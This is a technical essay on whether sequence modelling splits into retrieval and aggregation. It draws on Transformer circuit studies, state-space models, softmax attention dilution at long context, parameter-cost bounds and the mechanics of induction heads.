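# Retrieval and Aggregation as a Decomposition of Sequence Modelling: The Evidence from Transformer Circuits

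## What does it mean to split sequence modelling into retrieval and aggregation?

A language model is a program that estimates which token comes next in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model writes long texts by repeating this single step. Often the next token depends on one exact detail somewhere earlier, as in this message:

> Dr Okafor has moved to extension 4471. She is away on Monday but takes calls on every other day of the week. To reach her on Tuesday, dial extension

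The right continuation is 4471. Had the first sentence given 4417, the right continuation would be 4417, and nothing else in the message would help anyone work that out. A restaurant review is different:

> The soup was cold, the waiter forgot our drinks twice, and the bill came before the dessert. All in all, the evening was

"Disappointing" would fit, and so would a dozen other words. A reader who saw any two of the three complaints would still expect a negative adjective, in English, in the same mildly irritated tone, because this prediction depends only on the gist.

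One proposal about language models divides the work of carrying information along a sequence into two basic operations, retrieval and aggregation. *Retrieval* makes an output depend on a small set of earlier positions, selected by a query computed at the current position. *Aggregation* combines information from many positions into one vector (a list of numbers) whose size does not depend on the length of the text. Many tokens require both operations. For example, the last line of a letter depends on the recipient's name and on how formal the letter has been.

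Exact recall of any detail requires a memory that grows with the text, while a running summary needs little memory. If sequence modelling really does split into retrieval and aggregation, designers can give a model a small amount of the growing memory for retrieval and use summaries for the rest.

### How attention moves information

Most current language models are Transformers. At every position in the text, a Transformer keeps a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer reads it and adds its output back, and the final vector gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions,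 so attention is the Transformer's *sequence mixer*. Elhage and colleagues mostly analysed small models without MLP layers, which they call a major weakness of their work.

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ at every position. For its output at position $t$, the head compares the query there with the key of each position $j$ up to $t$, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

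$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad r_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

$d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns scores into weights. With four positions, scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 put 99.9% of the weight on the first position, so the head nearly copies that position's value. Four equal scores put 25% on each position, so the head averages the four values. The same formula therefore covers retrieval, aggregation and the cases in between.

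Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head has two separable parts. The QK circuit, made from the query and key weights, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit, made from the value and output weights, determines what it copies from them. In the message about Dr Okafor, a QK circuit could match the final "extension" to the position that holds 4471, and an OV circuit could then raise the score of 4471 as the next token. For this match to work, the position of 4471 must already hold a record that "extension" came just before it. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) therefore divides retrieval into three functions: carrying such context to the source position, matching the query to it, and copying the value.

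### Fixed-size states and the mixing matrix

To make these comparisons, attention has to store a key and a value for every earlier token. A state-space model (SSM) stores much less. It keeps a state $h_t$ of fixed size and updates it with each new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = B_t x_t + A_t h_{t-1}$$

The layer then computes its output from the updated state as $y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ controls what is added to the state, and $C_t$ controls what the output takes from it. In many recent SSMs, all three depend on the current token. Here, "SSM" also covers close relatives such as linear attention, which likewise compress the past into a fixed-size state. Any information these layers use from the past must fit in that state.

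The two mechanisms look very different, yet both compute a weighted sum over positions. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, write both as

$$Y = M(X)\,X$$

where $X$ holds one vector per token and row $t$ of the *mixing matrix* $M(X)$ lists how much output $t$ draws from each position. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, use nearly the same expression as their definition of a token mixer, with an extra matrix for the transformation that turns each token into a value. For attention, the entries of $M$ are the weights $a_{tj}$. For an SSM, unrolling the recurrence gives them, as *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows:

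$$M_{ij} = C_i^{\top} A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Information from position $j$ passes through every update in between before it reaches position $i$. Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs do not fit this form, because their updates are nonlinear.

A fixed-size state limits how many different tokens a layer can retrieve. If the state has $N$ dimensions, any block of $M$ that links a group of later positions to a group of earlier ones has rank at most $N$, because all the information between the groups passes through $N$ numbers per channel. If $K$ later tokens each need a different earlier token, the block must be close to a permutation matrix, which has one large entry in each row and column and has rank $K$. A single SSM layer can therefore do this only when $K$ is no larger than $N$, though a larger state or a stack of layers loosens the bound. *State Space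 Duality* notes that softmax attention's equivalent of $N$ is infinite, so it doesn't have this limit. The bound doesn't restrict aggregation either, because a matrix that averages everything needs only rank one.

### What ablation and activation patching can show

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but those positions may not affect the prediction. Researchers test whether they do by intervening on the model as it runs.

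*Ablation* removes a component's output, often by setting it to zero, and measures what the model loses. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, cut the language model Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those layers. This pruned model scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that requires the letter of the right option. Ablating either of the two heads lowered the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, but left scores on tests of factual knowledge at 39%. In the pruned model, then, each head is necessary for producing the letter and contributes almost nothing to the knowledge tests. The full model may have backup components that pruning removed.

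A drop in score after removing part of a model means little without a comparison, because removing any part might do damage. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) compares zeroing all the induction heads (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it) with zeroing an equal number of other heads chosen at random. Without induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on sequences with a hidden structure, and a model of 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads had small or negligible effects.

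Replacing a head's output with zero is still crude, because the head may never output zero in normal use, and later layers may fail simply because their input is unusual. Mean ablation uses the head's average output instead. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies it to masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Two heads in these models feed competing pathways, and removing either one shifts the prediction towards the other pathway's answer. An ablation's measured effect therefore includes the response of the remaining components, so a small drop in performance does not prove that a head is idle. Another head may have compensated for its removal.

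*Activation patching* is a narrower test. Researchers run a model on the message with 4471, run it again with 4417, and copy one head's output from the first run into the second. If the prediction moves back towards 4471, that output carried information about the number. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) combines ablation and patching on models that keep one stream of vectors for recording the context and another for making predictions. Ablating the three heads that most strongly recorded the previous token raised the loss on repeated patterns by 0.095 to 0.202 nats per token (a nat is the unit of prediction error), against 0.007 to 0.020 for control heads. In six of eight training runs, patching the strongest head restored between 23% and 50% of the lost preference for the right answer, so at least half of the effect passed through other parts of the model. The other two runs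 recovered 9% and 10%, no better than patches from random donors could achieve.

Neither method gives the whole route from input to output. For this reason, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) argue in *Every Component is a Lookup* that researchers must also establish how components feed into one another. They trace named paths through attention and MLP layers.

Both methods also suit retrieval better than aggregation. A phone extension sits in one place and has an obvious substitute. If one complaint is deleted from the review, the others still convey the gist, and few edits change the gist without changing something else. Circuit studies are therefore likely to find more retrieval than aggregation, whatever the true proportions are.

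### Three claims under one description

The language of retrieval and aggregation serves for three different claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The *within-head claim* is that each attention head first selects positions and then sums the values there. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, built a small programming language, RASP, on this idea. Its `select` operation marks which positions each position may draw on, and its `aggregate` operation averages the values at the marked positions. For example, if the values are 10, 20 and 30, and each position selects itself and everything before it, the outputs are 10, 15 and 20. The first output copies one value, and the last averages all three. A RASP program that reverses a word selects exactly one position for each output, while a program that computes how often the letter "a" occurs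 selects every position. Only `select` and `aggregate`, used together, move information between positions in RASP. *Tracr* (2023) explains that a select-aggregate pair roughly corresponds to an attention head, and RASP's position-by-position operations roughly correspond to MLP layers.

RASP idealises attention by making selections all-or-nothing, whereas real attention weights are graded. When Weiss and colleagues trained a small Transformer to reverse sequences, the second-layer head matched their program's selection pattern, but the first-layer head obtained the sequence length in a different way. The within-head claim still follows almost directly from the attention formula, so it is safe but not very informative.

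The *between-head claim* is that some heads mainly retrieve and others mainly aggregate. Although every head selects and sums, this could easily be false, because all heads might do a similar mixture of both. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) gave an early sign of variety. It showed that attention is the same computation as one update of a modern Hopfield network, a memory that returns either one stored pattern or an average over several, depending on how well separated the patterns are. It also measured how many positions each head in the language model BERT needs to reach 90% of its attention weight. In the lower layers, many heads typically needed more than half of all positions. Heads that needed at most 1/32 of positions were common in the middle layers, alongside fairly broad ones. The widths form a spectrum, and width alone doesn't show what a head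 does, because a head that attends to one position may be fetching a summary that an earlier head put there. Bick and colleagues (2025) describe such a pairing, in which Gather Heads condense segments of text and Aggregate Heads attend to the results.

The *general claim* is that any good sequence mixer, whatever its architecture, must perform both operations. The claim is about what modelling language requires, so a single kind of head that did both well would satisfy it. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* makes an analogy between attention and a database that files every item, and between an SSM and a brain with a finite, always active memory. It suggests that a combination may be more capable than either. *Hymba* (2024) uses a similar analogy, describing attention heads as snapshot memories and SSM heads as fading memories that keep the gist. *Attention, Dynamic Wave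 and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) reports a direct observation from a model with both kinds of layer. Attention links the pronoun "it" to "tree", while the recurrent layers appear to keep a running summary, but this observation rests on one example sentence.

The division into two roles is open to dispute. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) assigns three roles in mixed designs: global retrieval to full attention, nearby detail to local attention, and compact memory to recurrent modules. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four capabilities. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in mixed models the fixed-state layers help build the query that attention uses, so the layers that summarise also take part in retrieval.

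### Where the view comes from

The view has no single founding paper. It grew out of circuit studies and work on efficient architectures, and its earliest source is machine translation. Early neural translators compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and translated from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. Their model kept a vector for every source word and computed a weighted sum of those vectors for each output word, so that the decoder could selectively retrieve what it needed. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 17.82 to 26.75. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the older model kept the medical topic but lost the detail. Towards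 the end, it translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that meant "according to his state of health".

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, later measured this difference in an LSTM language model. The model used about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on its predictions, but replacing them with random text made the predictions worse, so the model kept rough information about the distant topic without the word order. It relied heavily on an added cache, which stored earlier words for lookup, to copy particular words from that far back. The model had never seen scrambled text in training, so the measured losses in performance are upper bounds. This matters little for the shuffling result, because the measured loss was already close to zero.

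Both papers contrast a summary with a lookup, but neither presents the two as a general decomposition of sequence modelling. RASP gave the earliest explicit two-step account in 2021, though only for what happens inside a head. The wider claim about architectures was published by 2024, when *Hymba* put attention heads and SSM heads side by side in the same layer so that the attention heads could recall and the SSM heads could summarise.

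## When is the split more than a relabelling?

In formal terms, the split needs three functions. A retriever $R$ takes the query at the current position and the context, and returns a set of positions $S_t$. An aggregator $A$ maps the tokens at those positions to a summary $s_t$. A predictor $g$ maps the summary to probabilities for the next token:

$$S_t = R(q_t, x_{1:t}), \qquad s_t = A(x_{S_t}), \qquad P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = g(s_t)$$

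The predictor receives only $s_t$. In the message about Dr Okafor, $R$ could return the position of 4471 and $A$ could copy the number. In the restaurant review, $R$ could return every position and $A$ could condense them into a general tone.

Every language model fits this description if $R$ and $A$ are unrestricted. If $R$ returns the whole context, $A$ is the entire model up to its final vector, and $g$ is the last step from that vector to the probabilities, then the equations hold exactly and no experiment could count against them. To be testable, the equations need limits on $R$ and $A$ that are set in advance.

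### Limits that give the split content

| Limit | What it rules out | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Small set: $S_t$ has at most $k$ positions, however long the text is | Returning the whole context | Predictions that get worse unless $k$ grows with the text |
| Query dependence: the choice of positions depends on $q_t$ | Fixed patterns, such as always taking the previous token | A new query over the same context leaves the selection unchanged |
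| Fixed-size summary: $s_t$ is a list of $m$ numbers of limited precision | Passing the context on unchanged | A task on which accuracy falls unless $m$ grows with the text |
| Simple $A$: for instance a weighted average and one linear map | Hiding the model inside $A$ | Selected tokens that yield the right prediction only after much more processing |

Neither limit is enough on its own. Under the small-set limit alone, $R$ could use the whole review to determine that the verdict is negative, then return only the position of "cold". $A$ would only have to turn "cold" into "disappointing", even though $R$ had already done a good deal of aggregation. Attention partly prevents this, because a head scores each position using only the query and that position's key. But in a deep model, earlier layers have already written context into the keys, so this restriction is strongest when applied to one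 layer at a time.

The fixed-size limit is just as weak by itself. Every Transformer predicts from a final vector whose length doesn't depend on the text, and a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole book. So the limit also needs a bound on precision, or on the computation used to decode the digits.

A strict small-set limit, on the other hand, rules out too much, because no small set is enough for a prediction that depends on an average over the text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of inputs, however many there are. The maximum of a list is sharp because it equals one of the items, whereas the average depends on all of them. A more plausible version of the limit gives the predictor the contents of at most $k$ positions and a summary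 of the whole text in $m$ numbers, where neither $k$ nor $m$ grows with the length of the text. A task that needs more information than this would refute that version.

The condition that the prediction depends only on $s_t$ is also demanding. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out when attention computes a posterior mean, the average of the values weighted by each source's probability. This mean is the best estimate under squared error, but it can lack information that the next token depends on. Suppose half the relevant positions hold "left", stored as −1, and half hold "right", stored as +1. Their mean is 0. A context that holds only "straight on", stored as 0, has the same mean, so a predictor that sees only the mean cannot tell the two contexts apart. Chedid therefore divides a model's excess prediction loss into loss from information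 missing from the summary and loss from errors by the part of the model that reads it, and only the first counts against the summary.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested something close to the small-set limit. In nine language models, they kept only the $N$ highest attention weights at every head, layer and position, and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the prediction loss within a chosen tolerance, such as 5% above the full model's. When they lengthened the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens and scored the same final 128 tokens each time, the required $N$ rose, though it fell as a share of the context. By this measure, the results contradict a limit with constant $k$ but are consistent with one in which $k$ grows more slowly than the context.

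Longer contexts also improved the full models' predictions, so the required $N$ may have risen because the extra text contained more worth retrieving. To control for this, Mudarisov and colleagues surrounded one supporting fact with up to 4,000 tokens of background. The fact's tokens moved down the attention ranking, and the required $N$ rose substantially in several models, though the effect was weak and uneven in a Qwen model. The method itself may also inflate $N$. Zeroing some attention weights without rescaling the rest shrinks a head's output, even if all the values are identical and a single token would have supplied the same information. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to one could reduce the required $N$ substantially.

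### How softmax moves between averaging and picking one item

The small-set limit is a yes-or-no condition, but softmax attention has no switch between a small set and a large one. Suppose that one target among $n$ tokens scores $D$ higher than the other $n-1$, which all have the same score. The shared part of the scores cancels, and the target's weight is

$$w = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}$$

As $D$ grows from 0, the weight rises from $1/n$, which gives a plain average, towards 1, which gives a copy of the target's value. With 1,000 tokens, the weight is 0.13 at $D=5$ and 0.96 at $D=10$. In between, the output is a blend of the target's value and the average of the other values, and any cut-off for calling the head a retriever is a convention.

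The weight also depends on the length of the text. At $D=10$, it falls from 0.96 to 0.18 when $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000. For the target to keep half the weight, its lead $D$ must equal $\ln(n-1)$, which grows slowly but without limit. It is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 11.5 for 100,000 and 13.8 for a million.

Veličković and colleagues proved that a trained Transformer can't keep its attention concentrated on a few items as the sequence grows indefinitely. With a finite vocabulary and fixed parameters, the attention scores are bounded, and so is $D$. Beyond a certain length, every weight therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. They saw this effect in a small model trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention concentrated on the right item at those sizes but spread towards uniform on larger sets.

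How soon this happens depends on the range of the scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, and reached 14.8 in one head. A head with the average gap could put at most 7% of its weight on any one token, even if every other token had the lowest score. To put half its weight on one token, it would need a gap of 8.3. At this length, then, only heads with an unusually wide range of scores can retrieve sharply.

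The Hopfield-network reading of attention leads to the same trade-off. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a stored pattern $x_i$ as

$$\Delta_i = x_i^\top x_i - \max_{j \ne i} x_i^\top x_j$$

For a stored pattern $x_i$, $\Delta_i$ is the pattern's match with itself minus its best match with any other pattern. If the query is close enough to $x_i$, the retrieval error has an upper bound proportional to $(N-1)\,e^{-\beta \Delta_i}$, where $N$ is the number of stored patterns and $\beta$ multiplies the scores before the softmax. The bound in the worked example has the same form: the weight that misses the target is at most $(n-1)e^{-D}$. Both bounds grow linearly with the number of competitors and shrink exponentially as the target's advantage over them increases.

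The Hopfield analysis also covers cases between returning one pattern and averaging all of them. If several patterns resemble one another and differ from the rest, the network settles near their average, in what Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. For example, if ten tokens out of 1,000 each score 10 higher than the others, the ten share 99.6% of the weight, about 10% each. The head has then selected ten positions and averaged them in a single step. The group narrows as $\beta$ increases. The difference between heads that retrieve and heads that aggregate is therefore only one of degree, unless the claim also specifies how small a retrieved set must be.

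### Attention dilution at a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, found the same shift from picking to averaging in a search task. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model, BlockSearch, receives a collection of documents and a question, and must write the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. It was trained on collections of 256 documents. On questions from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, it gave the right code 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, 18.8% with 5,000 and 0.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens).

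To find out why, they examined layer 19, where the model largely settles on the first digit of the code. They divided the layer's attention output into the part that came from the right document and the part from all the others. As the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, the right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, but the whole output shrank by only 36%. Later layers still received a vector of roughly normal size, but that vector was now an average over wrong documents. The layer had switched from retrieval to aggregation with no change in its parameters.

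As the number of documents grew, copying failed before ranking did. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still gave the right document the highest score for 33% of questions, while the model answered only 18.8% correctly. With 10,000 documents, that 33% fell to 8%. The worked example above captures only part of the problem because it holds the target's lead constant as the number of competitors grows. In BlockSearch, the right document's own score fell too.

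One remedy follows directly from the softmax formula. If the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of documents $N$, the model can multiply its scores by $s \log N$, where $s$ is a tuned constant. A document that leads a typical competitor by $\Delta$ then gets a weight of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{1 - s\Delta}}$$

This weight doesn't fall as $N$ grows, provided $s\Delta > 1$. Rescaling raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, though the right document still received only 0.019 of the attention weight at layer 19. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator gave only 2.5% accuracy, because a constant can't offset a sum that keeps growing.

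The other remedy, BlockSearch, enforces the small-set limit by scoring the documents at layer 16 and letting the later layers attend only to the 256 with the highest scores. This gave 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional retriever that compares a vector for the question with a vector for each document. The result supports the dilution account, although the limit also returns the later layers to the number of documents they processed in training, which may explain part of the gain. Google's larger Gemini-3-flash, with no training on the task, also fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range, though accuracy alone can't show that dilution was the cause.

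### What each operation costs

To require that $A$ be simple, we need a measure of simplicity. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts the parameters that a Transformer's MLP layers need to bring its error on a task below $\varepsilon$. If the count grows like $\varepsilon^{-1}$, halving the error doubles the count. If it grows like $\varepsilon^{-10}$, halving the error multiplies the count by about 1,000.

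By this measure, retrieving the top-scoring token is cheap, because multiplying all the scores by a large constant stretches the lead until the head copies that token almost exactly. Retrieving the token with the $k$-th highest score, for any $k$ from 2 upwards, is much harder. Sharp weights go to the top token instead, and flat weights mix the $k$-th token in with all the others, so that the MLP has to work out its value from the mixture. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as

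$$\varepsilon^{-\left(\frac{T-k}{n+1} - 1\right)}$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence and $n$ is the dimension of the head's vectors. For the second-highest score among 100 tokens and a head of dimension 9, the exponent is 8.8, so each halving of the error multiplies the bound by about 450.

The proof is a counting argument. There are so many possible sequences that two of them with clearly different $k$-th values must produce nearly the same attention output. If each MLP weight is capped at a fixed size, only a very large MLP can magnify this small difference enough to give the right answer for both. The bound concerns the worst case, with real-valued inputs and one head whose scores rise with the values it ranks. Another head, with a different query, might rank the same token first and retrieve it without a large MLP.

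An experiment on trained networks fits the theorem. Yu and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, then used a linear map to try to recover particular tokens from the vectors after the first attention layer. In a network with six heads per layer, the relative error for each head's top-scoring token fell from between 0.32 and 0.49 before training to about 0.03 afterwards. For the second-highest-scoring token, it stayed at about 0.4, so training had added no information about that token.

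*InfoFlow* also covers heads that pool fixed positions. In a one-layer network that learned to add up the first three of ten tokens, the head put a third of its attention weight on each of the three, whatever the tokens were. This head selects a small set, but its selection doesn't depend on the content of any query, so it aggregates but does not retrieve in the sense used here.

Global aggregation is the operation that needs many parameters in this framework. If a head gathers a whole sequence of $T$ tokens into a vector of $E$ numbers, with $E$ no larger than $T$, the MLP that follows needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-T/E}$ parameters. For 64 tokens and a vector of 16 numbers, halving the error multiplies the count by 16. The count grows this fast because the MLP must be able to recover individual tokens from the summary. The construction behind a related theorem packs the binary digits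 of many tokens into a few numbers and unpacks them again, which also shows how demanding it is to store a long text in one number. A plain average needs no such packing, because a head with equal weights computes it directly. *InfoFlow* does not cover such averages, since it applies only to targets that depend on a fixed number of positions, however long the text is.

Yu and colleagues found three modes in synthetic tasks: retrieval of the top token, global aggregation and pooling of fixed positions. They do not present the list as exhaustive, and they note that the modes' relevance to real Transformers needs further testing.

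### Why one round of retrieval may not be enough

In some tasks, no position is relevant by itself. Yu and colleagues use a target that takes the minimum over all pairs of tokens, where each token is a point in three dimensions:

$$F = \min_{s,t}\; 2\left(1 + x(s)^\top x(t)\right)$$

For points on a sphere of radius 1, this is the squared length of $x(s) + x(t)$, so the task is to find the two points that are closest to being opposite. If the sequence contains both the north pole and the south pole, the answer is 0. The north pole matters only because the south pole is also there, and a single query that scores positions one at a time cannot account for this.

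Two layers with one head each solve the task. In the first layer, each token's query gives the highest scores to tokens that point away from it, and the head copies the best match next to the token's own vector. An MLP then computes the dot product of the two. In the second layer, the final position retrieves the smallest of these products, and the output step converts it into the answer. There are 10,000 ordered pairs among 100 tokens, but this method needs only 100 parallel searches over 100 tokens, followed by one more search.

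The two-layer solution uses heads of dimension 6, and its number of parameters grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-1}$ at any sequence length. For a one-layer Transformer with a single head of the same size, the bound at 100 tokens is $\varepsilon^{-11.25}$, and the exponent grows in proportion to the length. Two passes of retrieval therefore succeed on this target where a single pass with a simple aggregator fails. Induction heads likewise depend on computation in an earlier layer.

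Allowing repeated passes weakens the small-set limit. If each of $h$ heads retrieves one position, a token's vector can carry information from $h+1$ original positions after one layer and from as many as $(h+1)^2$ after two. With eight heads, those limits are 9 and 81. After 20 layers, the limit no longer excludes anything. Anyone making a claim about a deep model therefore has to state how many rounds of retrieval the claim allows, or name the heads that carry them out.

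The number of heads matters as well. Yu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sums of several pairwise maxima, each with its own way of comparing tokens. The relative error was around $10^{-5}$ when each layer had as many heads as there were maxima. It was generally a hundred to a thousand times higher when either layer had one head fewer, although the gap narrowed at six maxima. We would expect this if each head can carry out only one retrieval at a time.

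*InfoFlow* also tests a harder target, finding the three points whose sum is shortest. Small two-layer networks failed on it, with a relative error above 0.85 at 16 tokens. Beyond 32 tokens the error approached 1, which is no better than always guessing the average. Doubling the number of heads or the width of the vectors made almost no difference. *InfoFlow* predicts, from the number of comparisons such a task requires, that any Transformer of fixed size will fail on it once the sequence is long enough. If ordinary language often called for comparisons among three distant words at once, a split into a few retrievals that need little computation would be inadequate, but these experiments don't show how often it does.

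### Memorising first and retrieving afterwards

Wang, Shi and Fox (2026), in *Test-time regression*, also divide the work of a sequence layer into two steps, but their steps are memorisation and retrieval. In the first, the layer fits a function $m_t$ that maps each key so far to its value:

$$m_t \approx \arg\min_m \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \le t} \gamma_i \,\lVert v_i - m(k_i)\rVert^2$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ determine how much each pair counts in the fit. In the second step, the layer applies the fitted function $m_t$ to the query, so its output is $y_t = m_t(q_t)$. This fitting is a form of regression, and it happens at test time because the layer fits a new function to each text as the model processes it.

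Linear attention makes it easy to compare this scheme with retrieval and aggregation. Its output, without normalisation, is a sum that allows two groupings:

$$\Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t \;=\; \sum_{i \le t} v_i \left(k_i^\top q_t\right)$$

On the right, the layer compares the query with every key and then sums the values, weighted by the results, which is graded selection followed by aggregation. On the left, it adds all the key-value pairs into one matrix before it has a query, then reads from that matrix with the query, which is memorisation followed by retrieval. The two sides are equal, so no measurement of the output can favour either description. They differ only in what the layer must store, which is every key and value on the right and a single matrix of fixed size on the left.

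Softmax attention doesn't allow this regrouping with a matrix of finite size, because the exponential applies to each key and query together. Wang and colleagues fit it into their scheme as local regression. For a given query, the layer computes the single value that best fits the stored values whose keys lie nearby, which is their weighted average. The derivation is exact if the model normalises its queries and keys to length 1. Memorisation here amounts to storing every key-value pair, and all the averaging happens when the query arrives, whereas linear attention and SSMs compress the pairs beforehand.

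The memorise-first description also explains an error that linear attention makes when keys overlap. Suppose the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have the values 5 and 8. For the query $(1, 0)$, linear attention returns $5 + 0.6 \times 8 = 9.8$ instead of 5, because it adds part of the second value. An exact least-squares fit corrects for the overlap and returns 5. Wang and colleagues show that linear attention is this fit without the correction. Linear attention is therefore the best possible linear memory only if the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which requires that there be no more keys than dimensions. They derive gated linear attention and SSMs such as Mamba-2 in the same way, with weights $\gamma_i$ that shrink as a key-value pair gets older. They also tested several kinds of layer on an artificial series whose behaviour changed after the first quarter. Linear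 attention predicted worst, while softmax attention adapted quickly to the change.

The triviality objection applies to this scheme too, because the output of any such layer depends on the context and the query, and so can always be called a context-dependent function applied to the query. The scheme's content comes from the choice of weights, function class and fitting method, and from results that follow from those choices, such as the leakage. *It's All Connected*, by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, similarly treats both Transformers and recent recurrent models as associative memories.

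The order of the steps matters most when the query comes late. Suppose a message lists 500 people with their extensions, and the name of the person to call appears only in the last line. A layer with a fixed-size state must compress the list before it has the name, and no later query can recover a number that the state has lost. A softmax layer still has all 500 entries when the name arrives. But a Transformer built from softmax layers can also compress early. If its Gather Heads condense segments of the list and its Aggregate Heads attend only to the results, that circuit can't use a detail missing from a segment's summary, even though the attention layers still store the original tokens.

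## How does an induction head retrieve, and when does it also aggregate?

An induction head raises the score of token B after token A if B has followed A earlier in the text. Take this memo:

> Send the invoices to Maro Quill by Friday. If anything is missing, phone Maro

A model would not predict "Quill" from general knowledge of English, but the first sentence pairs the two names. Suppose each name is a single token, with "Maro" as A and "Quill" as B.

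The circuit has two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a *previous-token head*, attends from each position to the one before it. At "Quill", it copies the identity of "Maro" into the residual stream, which then holds both names. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Maro" compares the current token with these records of preceding tokens. The best match is at "Quill", so the head copies "Quill", raising its score.

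| Head | Moves information | Query holds | Key holds | Value holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | from the first "Maro" to "Quill" | the position of "Quill" | the position of the first "Maro" | "Maro" |
| Induction head | from "Quill" to the second "Maro" | "Maro", the current token | "Maro", the token before "Quill" | "Quill" |

When the induction head attends to "Quill", its OV circuit copies that token's identity. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that this identity hardly matters to the QK circuit, which needs only the identity of the token before it. The paper also reports evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Maro" and copies its position to the second "Maro", and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

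Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the circuit directly in the weights of a small model trained to give an item's label from a list of item-label pairs. The model had two attention layers with one head each. In a simplified version, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that just three of these mattered. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the matching label, and one outputs that label. When they restricted training to those three, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

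Only the induction head retrieves under the definition used here, because the previous-token head attends to the preceding token regardless of the query's content. Muşat and colleagues, however, describe both heads as retrieving.

### The evidence in small and large models

To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't meet these criteria by relying on familiar word pairs.

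"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 Transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It gauged how much each model learned from context by measuring how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gain rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models did not develop induction heads and showed little of the gain.

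The change also caused the errors one would expect from induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the gain, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix every key with the key of the preceding token, in a proportion learned during training:

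$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

This gives a single layer the shifted keys that normally require a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop the gain, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

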